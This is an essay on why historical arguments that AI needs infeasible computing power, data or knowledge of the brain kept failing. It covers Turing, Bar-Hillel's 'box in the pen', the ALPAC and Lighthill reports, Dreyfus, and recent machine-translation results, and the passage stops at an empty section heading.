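# Why arguments that AI needs infeasible computing power or data kept failing

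## How an argument that AI is infeasible works

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work for which people use their minds, such as translating a letter, recognising a face or proving a theorem. Human-level AI would be able to do nearly all of that work. Since the 1950s, critics have argued that human-level AI, or AI that does a large part of that work, needs more computing power, more data or a better understanding of the brain than anyone could obtain. In these feasibility arguments, the critic reasons from a shortage of some resource that nobody can build a certain kind of AI, either ever or before a certain date.

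Some of these arguments are theorems and others are a few lines of arithmetic about the price of chips, but nearly all of them share one form:

1. Reaching the goal takes at least an amount R of some resource.
2. The amount available, A, is below R and will stay below it, either for good or until some date.
3. So the goal is out of reach, for good or until that date.

The conclusion follows from the two premises, so the disputes are about the premises, and mostly about two phrases that are easy to overlook, "at least" and "will stay". Suppose that training some system would cost a billion dollars with today's methods and that the richest laboratory has ten million. Those figures show that the laboratory cannot train the system today with current methods. They don't show whether a cheaper method exists or whether the budget will grow.

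A critic can at least try to put numbers on R and A when the resource is computing power or data. When it is knowledge of the brain, the first premise is that researchers must first find out how the brain sees, reasons or learns, and A is whatever neuroscientists currently know. The argument has the same form, but because this knowledge has no unit, it is much harder to tell how large the shortage is or when it has ended.

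### The basic vocabulary

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs that pass numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic, loosely like signals passing between brain cells. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) defines a network's parameters as the learned numerical values that determine how it processes inputs and generates outputs.

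Training is the process that sets those values. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI forecasting, describes it as trial and error on a massive scale. In his example, a speech-recognition model guesses the words in a recording and then receives the right answer, millions of times. The training program shifts the parameters slightly in whatever direction would have made the errors smaller. Running a model, which engineers call inference, means using it after training. A large language model, the type behind most chatbots, produces text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The USCC gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model may handle as "un", "believe" and "able". Tokens are also the usual measure of how much text went into training.

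A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such operations a machine performs each second. People often confuse the two, though they are as different as distance and speed. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks these figures, estimated that the largest known training run as of September 2026, for the model Grok 4, used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. A machine working at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need nearly 16,000 years to do that many operations, which is why developers spread the work over many chips. The same machine might easily be fast enough to run a finished model. Arguing that computers are too slow to train a system is therefore different from arguing that they are too slow to run it.

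Better methods also reduce, over time, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance, which is called algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes it both as a drop in the training compute needed for a given capability and as a rise in the capability obtained from a given amount of compute. Multiplying training compute by the gain from better methods gives effective compute. A laboratory that uses five times as many FLOP, with methods that need half as many for the same result, has ten times the effective compute. The counterpart for data is data efficiency, which is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill.

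### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A lower bound on R is an amount that every method must use, including methods nobody has thought of. An upper bound is an amount that is enough for at least one method. Upper bounds are easy to get, because the amount of R that any working method uses is one. In the blog post *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computation theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes algorithms as "ultimate barriers to lower bounds", since once a method exists, nobody can prove that the task needs more than the method uses.

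The first premise of a feasibility argument covers all methods, so a sceptic needs a lower bound on the computing power or data that any method would require. Sceptics usually have only an estimate for one particular method, such as copying a brain cell by cell or exhaustive search (trying every possibility in turn). Such an estimate is an upper bound on the minimum needed. If it comes to a million times more than anyone can supply, nobody will use that method soon, but this doesn't show that other methods are infeasible.

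When a method has been used for a long time, it is easy to assume that no faster one exists. At school, children learn to multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other. Scientific American's *Mathematicians still don’t know the fastest way to multiply numbers* recounts that mathematicians believed for millennia that this was the fastest way, until Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster one in 1960. Multiplying 10a+b by 10c+d requires ac, bd and the sum ad+bc, which takes four multiplications if each product is computed separately. Because ad+bc equals (a+b)(c+d) − ac − bd, three are enough, with a little extra adding. For long numbers, the method splits each number into halves, then splits the halves again, and the saving compounds with each split. Multiplying two 1,024-digit numbers takes 1,048,576 single-digit multiplications by the school method and roughly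 59,000 by Karatsuba's.

Experts make the same mistake about far better methods. By 2021 the best known method for multiplying two n-digit numbers took about n log n steps. David Harvey, one of the two people who found it, writes in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (2026) that this number of steps "was widely believed to be optimal". In October 2026 OpenAI published a method, found by its AI, in which the number of steps grows slightly more slowly.

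A proof that a computation needs some minimum number of operations supports the claim that AI is infeasible only if the builders of AI must obey the proof's conditions. The Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, shows why this matters. Since 1965 the standard method has taken about N log N operations for N samples. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that about N times the square root of log N operations are enough and that no method can use fewer, within a model that counts only weighted sums of two values. According to *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026), earlier proofs that N log N was necessary all relied on restrictions. Those proofs were correct, but one from 1973, for example, covered only calculations in which no constant is larger than one, so it put no limit on methods that use larger constants.

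The two bounds are often far apart. For example, the permanent is a number computed from a square table of numbers with n rows. Anthropic and OpenAI both proved in November 2026 that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute it grows faster than any fixed power of n. Aaronson (2026) points out in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, vastly more than the proven minimum. The true R lies somewhere between the two, so a critic who gave 2ⁿ as the requirement would be giving the upper bound.

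People also assume some lower bounds without proof. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether any setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves three variables. Exhaustive search tries up to 2ⁿ settings, which for 100 variables would take about 40 million years at 10¹⁵ settings a second. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method must take time that grows exponentially with n, and theorists derived many other lower bounds from it. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, and so did Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), so all the bounds that rested on it lost their support.

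That didn't help anyone solve an actual 3-SAT problem, though. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Stefan Szeider found that the version of OpenAI's method with the best guarantee is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could hold. Theorems of this sort describe how the computation needed grows as problems become endlessly large. They are a poor guide to the computation needed for one problem of a definite size, such as human-level AI, and can make it look either easier or harder than it is.

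The most important upper bound in this debate comes from the brain. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) grants that powerful enough computers could in principle do what the brain does, and asks how much power would suffice. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough. Less might be enough, because a machine that reproduced the brain's workings would also reproduce whatever computation the brain uses to cope with slow and unreliable cells, and another design might not need it.

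Optimists can misuse an upper bound too. An amount of computing is enough only if the software and data are also available. The best-known forecast that starts from the brain, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" of 2020, estimates the computing needed to train a brain-sized model by brute-force trial and error, and when somebody could afford it. Karnofsky, in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, defends the forecast but concedes that it "acts as if" developers will build AI in that one way and as if computing were the only major obstacle, neither of which he believes. Training data for some crucial task could prove very hard to get, which would make the date later, and a breakthrough in design could make it much earlier. So Karnofsky uses the calculation to decide which dates would be surprising, not to predict an exact year.

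### Four ways the argument breaks

A feasibility argument can go wrong in four ways, and several often happen together.

- R was the cost of one method. In this case the argument was unsound on the day its author made it, whatever happened afterwards. The school method of multiplication was never a floor, even while everyone thought it was.
- A grew. The estimate of R may have been perfectly good, but somebody built more machines, spent more money or collected more data than the critic thought possible.
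- Methods improved. The same general approach came to need less computing or less data, so R fell towards A.
- Builders reached the goal by another route, without the step that the critic took to be unavoidable. Arguments about knowledge of the brain are especially open to this, because a system might do a task well although its builders have no idea how brains do it.

An argument that AI is infeasible can be right about how long exhaustive search would take and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Nobody will ever try every setting of the variables in a 3-SAT problem with a thousand variables, but engineers solve much larger ones every day because the problems that come up in practice have structure that a good program can exploit.

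### How fast a gap closes

Suppose an argument correctly puts the required amount, R, at a million times the available supply, A. If supply grows by a factor of g each year, the gap closes after log(R/A) / log(g) years. If supply doubles every 18 months, closing the gap takes about 20 doublings, or 30 years, since 2²⁰ is slightly over a million. If effective supply grows tenfold a year, it takes six years.

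| Growth of supply | Gap of a thousand | Gap of a million | Gap of a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months | 15 years | 30 years | 60 years |
| 2.5-fold a year | 7.5 years | 15 years | 30 years |
| 5-fold a year | 4.3 years | 8.6 years | 17 years |
| 10-fold a year | 3 years | 6 years | 12 years |

These rates are realistic. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, not counting gains from better methods.

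A critic can therefore be right that something is infeasible now but wrong, using the same measurement of R and A, that it will be infeasible for this century. The length of the wait depends at least as much on the growth rate as on the size of the gap. If supply doubles every 18 months, something will stay out of reach for 75 years only if the shortfall is a factor of about 10¹⁵. If supply grows tenfold a year, the shortfall would have to be 10⁷⁵.

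No supply grows tenfold a year for 75 years. Part of the recent growth comes from rising budgets, and budgets have limits. The two factors in effective compute are also not independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured progress in methods comes from innovations that help only as training compute grows. A critic may well be right that growth will slow, but an argument that relies on a slowdown needs evidence for it.

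Exhaustive search is the exception. Each extra variable in 3-SAT doubles the number of settings to check, so if computing power doubles every 18 months, the search can handle only one more variable every 18 months. Critics were right that faster machines will never overcome this growth. Progress on such problems has to come from a better method or a different approach.

### What counts as failure

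"Infeasible" can mean that nobody can do something with present resources, that nobody will do it by some date, or that nobody could ever do it. Critics have not always made clear which they meant, and readers tend to assume they meant the last.

To show that human-level AI is impossible in principle, a critic has to prove that it needs more computing power or data than the physical world could supply, or explain why no amount would be enough. The human brain makes this difficult, because it does human-level mental work inside one skull with a modest amount of energy and a few decades of experience. A critic who says that no amount of computing power or data would be enough therefore has to name something that brains have and machines must lack, which is no longer an argument about quantities. It is much easier to argue that nobody will build human-level AI by a given date. That argument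 can rest on current prices and a defensible guess about growth, and it can be right.

A feasibility argument fails when one of its premises proves false or when somebody does what the critic called infeasible. If the critic said it couldn't be done by a certain date and nobody has done it by then, the critic was right about the date, even if somebody does it ten years later.

None of this depends on human-level AI having arrived, and as of December 2026 people disagree about whether it has. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, an essay looking back at Cotra's forecast, gives a range of current expectations from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with the later dates mostly from people who expect present methods to fail. An argument that human-level AI is infeasible can therefore have a plainly false premise even though nobody can yet check its conclusion. Showing that R was too high does not show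 that the goal is near, because some other resource may have been lacking all along.

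## Knowledge too vast to store or learn, 1950–1966

People draw on an enormous number of facts to hold a conversation or translate a letter, and they never think about most of these facts. In the 1950s, somebody usually had to write each fact into the computer. The earliest arguments about whether AI was feasible started from that difficulty, and they concerned knowledge much more than speed.

### Turing's estimate

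In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated how much storage a machine would need to play the imitation game well. In this game, an interrogator questions a person and a machine by typed messages and tries to tell which is which. Estimates of the brain's storage at the time ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. Turing leaned towards the low end, and thought that most of the store probably held visual impressions and only a very small fraction served the higher kinds of thinking. He would have been surprised if the game needed more than 10⁹ bits, at least against a blind opponent. He put the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at 2 × 10⁹ bits. Engineers could already build a store of 10⁷ bits, about a hundredth of what he thought the game might need. He thought existing machines were probably fast enough, since their parts worked about a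 thousand times faster than nerve cells.

The problem was the labour of filling the store. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if none of their work was discarded. At that rate they would write about 1.1 × 10⁹ digits by working every day, so the estimate holds only if they hardly ever take a day off. Turing suggested that a faster method was desirable.

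Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with little mechanism and lots of blank sheets, so that programmers could write something like it fairly easily. As a first guess, he assumed that teaching the program would take about as much work as teaching a human child. The first child machine would probably be a poor one, so the experimenter would try another and see whether it learned better. This process would do the work of natural selection much faster, because an experimenter, unlike evolution, can look for the cause of a weakness.

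Turing had seen both the difficulty and a way round it ten years before anybody based an impossibility argument on that difficulty. His estimate of sixty workers for fifty years applied only to writing the program by hand. His storage figure does look low now, since the language models that hold typed conversations have billions of parameters of several bits each, though nobody has shown that good conversation needs that many. These models also learn from far more text than any child encounters.

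### The box in the pen

Machine translation was the first large-scale attempt to write the knowledge in by hand. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician, took it up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1951, and believed that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world working on it more than half-time. In *Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1953) wrote that accurate, fully automatic translation would need trillions of bits of storage, programs that could learn, or some combination of the two, and that it was out of the question in the near future.

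By 1958, the equivalent of more than 200 people worked full time on machine translation, and the year's spending had reached about three million dollars. After visiting most of the American groups, Bar-Hillel argued in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) that they were wrong to aim for translation with no human editor that matched the quality of an average qualified translator. An appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, set out his case that this goal was infeasible.

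Bar-Hillel's argument starts with a short passage from a children's story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Bar-Hillel assumed that "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and a playpen. Anyone who knows English picks the playpen without noticing the ambiguity. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program would enable a computer to reach the same reading.

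Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum set off much of the early research, had suggested that a reader who sees enough words on either side of an ambiguous word can always decide what it means. Bar-Hillel answered that intelligent readers can do this because they also use what they already know. Nothing in the story gives the meaning of "pen". Readers work it out because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Relying on which words tend to occur together can also mislead. A program that picks the writing sense whenever "inkstand" appears nearby will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

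Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why the machine couldn't be given this knowledge. He answered that it would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, since a rule added for boxes and pens wouldn't help with the next example. He called the idea "utterly chimerical" and argued that the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People don't keep all of this in memory but work it out when they need it. A machine might conceivably do the same, but Bar-Hillel knew of no serious proposal for making it draw the conclusions a person would draw in the same situation.

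He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences turn up, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. But if they sometimes do, anyone who promises translation of human quality has to employ a human editor. He also warned against being impressed by partial success. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible renderings, and a program that cut them to about eighty would seem nearly finished. But about eighty renderings remain when four words still have three possible meanings each, and settling those could take many times the effort already spent.

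If we treat this as a feasibility argument, R is everything a reader might need to know and A is what people can write into a machine. Much of the argument was sound. Counting nearby words does fail on the inkstand example, and the missing knowledge is knowledge about the world. The point about infinity is weaker, because by Bar-Hillel's own account people infer the endless facts from a limited store, and a computer can easily work out that eight is more than five. The hard part is picking the one conclusion that matters for the sentence at hand. On this step, the argument rested on the lack of any proposal in 1960, which is weak evidence about 1990 or 2020.

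The argument eventually failed because it assumed that knowledge gets into a machine only if people put it there piece by piece. Bar-Hillel did not hold this assumption consistently. In the same survey, he doubted that machines would ever reliably translate well unless their programs enabled them to learn, which left open the possibility that learning machines could. Two years later, in *The Future of Machine Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1962) called complete automation "wholly utopian" and speculation about learning machines for translation premature at best.

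He also wavered about how long the obstacle would last. In the demonstration he puts the goal beyond "the foreseeable future", but in the survey he puts it out of reach "altogether".

### The ALPAC report

Six years later, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, appointed to advise the American government, reached the shorter-term conclusion (ALPAC, 1966). It defined machine translation as going from a source text to a useful translation with no human translating or editing, and found that by this definition nobody had yet translated general scientific text by machine and nobody was about to. When the Georgetown University project tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to edit it, and the process took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation. In a test with Russian physics papers, people who read raw machine output were 10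 percent less accurate and 21 percent slower than people who read a human translation, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. The sample outputs that the committee printed contain many examples of Bar-Hillel's problem. One program produced "cells of different tissues" and the Air Force's produced "cages of different fabrics" for the same phrase, because the Russian words can mean either.

ALPAC's judgement of machine translation was correct for the 1960s, but the report did not claim that it would always be impossible. It printed a letter from Victor Yngve, who led the MIT group, saying that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day but needed basic knowledge that nobody yet had. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, a history of the episode, writes that the report nevertheless ended substantial American funding for some twenty years and left most people believing that machine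 translation was hopeless.

### Ten parameters a second

Even if people could not write the knowledge into a machine, the machine might still learn it from examples, as Turing had hoped. In *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), the psychologist George Miller and the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that a childhood is far too short for one simple kind of learner to learn a language.

Miller and Chomsky argued against a model that chooses each word by looking up the previous k words in a table of probabilities. With a vocabulary of D words, the table may need up to Dᵏ entries. To see how large k must be, they took an ordinary sentence whose second word, "people", requires the plural "are" fifteen words later. So k must be at least 15, and with a vocabulary of only a thousand words the table has 1,000¹⁵ = 10⁴⁵ entries, far more than the fastest computer could estimate.

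They then made the task as easy as they reasonably could by assuming that the learner tracks only categories of words, such as nouns and verbs, and that on average only four categories can follow at any point. This shrinks the table to 4¹⁵ entries, or about 10⁹. They put childhood at 10⁸ seconds, a little over three years, so the child would have to learn ten values every second, asleep or awake, and would need to hear each string several times before the values were reliable. Even if childhood lasted ten years, the child would have to learn about three values a second.

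The arithmetic is right, but the values don't have to be learned separately, as the computer scientist Peter Norvig pointed out decades later in *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*. Most possible strings are never said, and a learner can set their probabilities near zero all at once. This technique, called smoothing, uses a single rule to give every unseen string a small probability, for instance based on how common its shorter pieces are. The learner then keeps adjusting the values for the strings that do occur. Norvig also denies that a billion is an absurd number of things to know about a language. English speakers know that people talk about "the big game" and not "the large game", along with an enormous number of similar facts.

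Chomsky offered "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as a grammatical sentence that no English speaker had encountered, and the same words in reverse order as an ungrammatical one that was equally new. A model that relies only on the word strings it has seen should give both a probability of zero. Norvig reports that Fernando Pereira trained a model on newspaper text in 2001, with words grouped into categories, and that it rated the grammatical version 200,000 times more probable. Norvig repeated the experiment with a cruder model, using books published before 1955 to exclude Chomsky's own sentence, and got a ratio of about 10,000.

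Neural networks take the sharing much further. Each training example slightly adjusts a large share of the parameters, so learning a billion parameters doesn't require a billion separate lessons. Taking one more word into account also doesn't multiply the number of parameters by a thousand, as it does with the table.

Miller and Chomsky were right that nobody could fill in their table, and Norvig agrees that a model of that kind is not a serious account of how people use language. Linguists still dispute how children learn it. Piantadosi (2024), in *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, argues that modern language models undermine strong claims that language is innate, while other linguists object that an engineering product is poor evidence about people. Engineers can leave that question open, since a machine doesn't have to learn language the way a child does.

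### Where the knowledge came from

In the late 1980s, researchers at IBM stopped writing translation rules and began estimating them from data. Their program used millions of sentences that already existed in two languages, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French, to work out how often each word in one language corresponded to each word in the other. The rest of the field followed during the 1990s. Norvig spent about fourteen years trying to make language models work with logical rules before he switched, and he saw everyone around him do the same and nobody switch the other way.

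A section of Bar-Hillel's 1960 survey had warned against overestimating statistics. He insisted that a machine should never choose between meanings merely because one is more frequent, since its output would then be smooth and grammatical but sometimes wrong, and the reader could not tell where. Statistical systems did make such mistakes, because they mostly relied on short phrases and frequencies. Macklovitch (1995) still cited Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the pen as proof of "the inescapable need for extra-linguistic knowledge".

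Neural networks acquired that knowledge by learning to predict text. From about 2014, researchers replaced the tables of phrases with neural networks that take in a whole sentence and produce its translation one token at a time. Developers of large language models then trained mostly on ordinary text, without aiming at translation. A network predicts the next word in millions of stories, manuals and online arguments better if its parameters reflect which things fit inside which. Nobody has to enter the size of a toy box by hand, because people have written a great deal about toys, boxes and playpens, and the regularities in what they wrote carry the information.

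The universal encyclopedia therefore already existed, scattered through everything people had written, and nobody had to turn it into a list of facts first. Bar-Hillel was right that good translation needs knowledge of the world, and he had even named learning as a way to acquire it, but he underestimated how far learning would go. Models acquired the missing scheme for drawing the right conclusions as a by-product of training, along with the facts, and nobody has yet written down a scheme that works.

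Today's chatbots interpret "The box was in the pen" correctly. This proves little by itself, because the example is famous and their training text is bound to include discussions of it. Tests on new documents are better evidence.

### Translation in 2025 and 2026

The main test is run each year by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose organisers have people and dozens of programs translate new texts. The subtitles of their reports, which *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) lists, give a fair idea of the pace of progress. They were "LLMs are here but not quite there yet" in 2023 (LLMs are large language models), "The LLM era is here but MT is not solved yet" in 2024, and "Time to stop evaluating on easy test sets" in 2025.

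The 2025 round, reported in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), deliberately used harder texts, selected with a program that predicts which documents will be difficult to translate. Professional annotators marked the errors in the output of 60 systems and in the human translations. The human translation was in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, and at least one machine did better in each of the other nine. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model, was the best system overall. Bar-Hillel's standard was the average work of a qualified translator, and he had said that he was comparing only averages. Machines have now met that standard on many kinds of text and between many languages.

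They don't meet that standard everywhere. Kocmi and colleagues found that speech was the hardest material, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. The best systems also still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and, in some languages, grammatical gender. Literary text was the easiest, but the English sample was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, so the result is weak evidence of how well the systems would translate a difficult novel. Cohere, a company that builds translation models, reports in *North Small Translate* (2026) that the best systems have mostly solved an older test, WMT24++, and that the 2026 test is significantly harder.

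According to *In the Blind* (2026), that year's judges recorded 561,481 errors across 48 systems and graded about half of the errors as major. The total covers both weak and strong systems, so it shows that the test can still tell systems apart but does not measure how good the best ones are.

Where machines do win, the pattern is nearly the opposite of the smooth sentences with the wrong meaning that Bar-Hillel expected. In the ratings in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), the best machines beat the human translation on accuracy but clearly trail it in fluency.

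Bar-Hillel's practical advice has also held up better than his demonstration. For sixty years he was right about every system built, and in the meantime he recommended that machines draft translations and people correct them. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic judge ranked the 2026 entries. Machine translations edited by people came first, with an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. However, the judge was itself a language model, and it may favour translations that stay close to the structure of the original, as edited machine output tends to. Its developers could not rule this out without human ratings.

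## Searches too large and computers too slow, 1957–1976

Researchers working on games and logic had few facts to enter, since the rules of chess fit on a page, but they struggled with the number of possibilities such rules allow. A player with b moves to choose from at each of d turns faces bᵈ possible sequences. With ten choices at each turn, three turns allow a thousand sequences and twenty allow 10²⁰. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion, and critics of AI relied on it heavily from the late 1950s.

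### The size of chess and Go

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, gave the first well-known figures for chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). He took about 30 legal moves as typical, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 10³ possibilities. A game lasts about forty such pairs, which makes 10¹²⁰ possible games. He wrote that a machine checking one game every microsecond would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his own figures give about 3 × 10¹⁰⁶ years. He also considered a dictionary that lists the right move for every position, but rejected it because there are around 10⁴³ positions. That number is far smaller than 10¹²⁰ because many different orders of moves lead to the same position. The 10¹²⁰ figure therefore applies only to one wasteful method of achieving perfect play.

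Shannon concluded that perfect chess was impractical, that playing legal moves was trivial, and that programmers should aim for a skilful game in between. His program would look a few moves ahead, score each position it reached, and pick a move assuming the opponent would always choose the reply worst for the machine. The score is mostly a count of pieces, with 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, plus small corrections for features such as weak pawns.

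He also pointed out a mistake in Edgar Allan Poe's argument that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a person inside because it sometimes lost, and a real machine would always win. There was a person inside, but the argument was bad, since a machine that sometimes wins is much easier to design than one that always wins.

Go is harder than chess for both parts of Shannon's design, the search and the evaluation of positions. The board has 361 points, and a typical position allows roughly 250 legal moves. A game lasts about 150 moves, so there are around 10³⁶⁰ possible games. Counting pieces is also a poor way to judge who is winning, because all the stones are alike and their value depends on the shapes they form across the board.

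### Simon's forecasts and Dreyfus's attack

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, thought they could solve the explosion with heuristics, rules of thumb that their programs used to decide which branches to ignore. Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes the talk in which they announced that there were now machines that think, learn and create. They expected these machines to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Simon, who gave the talk, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would discover and prove an important new theorem and would write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

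Simon's best-known forecast was that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Writers usually date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down many early forecasts for Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. He also gives the rest of the passage, in which Simon expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings or dealing with others face to face. That makes the forecast milder, but Simon still said machines would be technically able to do any work, and in 1980 they were far from able to.

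Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Others in the field were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27 percent said computers would reach adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42 percent said it would take more than fifty.

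In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation research institute, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared the forecasts with the results. He reported that a ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell and Simon's chess program in 35 moves in October 1960. He wrote that, two years before Simon's deadline, no program could play even amateur chess. He saw the same pattern in theorem proving and translation, where early success on easy cases led to large promises and then very little progress.

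Dreyfus thought the explosion was the reason. He argued that every known heuristic either threw away moves that might be good or left the search tree growing exponentially. Human players consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move. Dreyfus examined one player who, thinking aloud, first noticed that a rook was undefended and only then started to calculate. Dreyfus called the noticing "zeroing in" and the calculating "counting out", and held that computers could only count out.

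Dreyfus's second argument was that scoring positions is circular. Whether a piece is in danger depends on who is ahead, who is attacking and whether checkmate is threatened, and these depend on which pieces are in danger. A program must either stop evaluating at some point, which makes its play crude, or continue forever. People avoid the problem by leaving their definitions vague until they need them. Dreyfus concluded that "the boundary is near" and that machines able to go beyond it would not be digital computers.

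Dreyfus was plainly right about the forecasts. Computers took forty years, not the predicted ten, to beat the world chess champion. Muehlhauser had suspected that the paper was poor, but after reading it he judged its criticisms largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers of the time hardly answered it, though Seymour Papert of MIT drafted a reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which has a chapter headed "Liars?" on whether Simon hid the difficulties.

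Dreyfus's argument is weakest where it moves from the programs of 1965 to digital computers in general. As Muehlhauser notes, Dreyfus often writes "digital computer" when his argument covers only the programming methods of the day. One of his own examples should have made him more careful, because it showed that a better method could sometimes avoid the combinatorial explosion without anything like human insight. Newell and Simon's logic program, which used heuristics, had proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it. Hao Wang's program proved all 52 in under five minutes without heuristics, because Wang had found a better procedure for that kind of logic.

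### Lighthill's report

Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university research, wanted an outsider's opinion of AI and asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains his survey and replies to it. He approved of work on practical automation and on computer models of the brain, but found little to justify the general research between them, which he called "building robots".

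Lighthill singled out one general cause of the field's disappointments, which was that researchers had failed to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. As a program's store of knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine the items grows explosively. In theorem proving, he wrote, this rapidly cancelled any gain from faster computers. Programs succeeded only if programmers built in a great deal of human knowledge about one narrow subject, as in a program that worked out chemical structures from laboratory data. Chess programs had reached the standard of an experienced amateur, and he credited the people who had devised the scoring formula.

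Terry Winograd's widely admired program, which discussed coloured blocks on an imaginary table in ordinary English, did not change Lighthill's view either. It needed a large computer to hold even a slow conversation about the blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent its methods from being extended to a much wider subject. He reported that people who had studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect, in the twentieth century, a general system that could learn and handle a large body of knowledge.

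That forecast was correct, and Lighthill deliberately said nothing about the years after 2000. His judgments about particular tasks were less accurate. He thought that machine recognition of handwriting was "completely out of reach" and that programs could learn to recognise spoken words only from a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits. By the late 1990s banks were using trained neural networks to read handwritten cheques, and shops sold dictation programs with vocabularies of tens of thousands of words. The combinatorial explosion had prevented neither advance, because a program that learns doesn't have to try every combination of what it knows.

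British AI research suffered immediately. The introduction to the archived report describes a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and the council, which lasted almost a decade. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Large-scale funding returned after 1982 with the Alvey Programme, a national computing project. AI research in the United States also faced cuts, but one historian of the field describes the years from about 1975 as a boom.

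Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, objected in the same volume that the middle category, which Lighthill had condemned, had its own aim of finding out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. John McCarthy of Stanford, who had named the field, wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill "had his shot at AI and missed", and made a point similar to Sutherland's.

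McCarthy answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, whereas Lighthill had written as though it had only recently upset their plans. Lighthill had also used "heuristic" to mean stored human knowledge, when it usually means a device for reducing the explosion. McCarthy granted that some people had briefly hoped for too much from general-purpose theorem provers. He also corrected Lighthill's account of chess. Experiments had shown that a program usually goes wrong because it never examined the right line of play, so the procedure for choosing which branches to examine matters more than the formula for scoring positions.

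This was a good answer to the claim that the field had overlooked the explosion. It did not show that the known heuristics were good enough, and McCarthy did not claim that they were. He complained that colleagues wrote papers announcing that a computer had done something new, without explaining how. He thought AI had progressed faster than most social sciences but more slowly than many physical sciences. He had also bet £250 that chess programs would be much better by 1978. He lost the bet that year, when the Scottish master David Levy beat the best program in a match.

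### The dispute between Moravec and McCarthy

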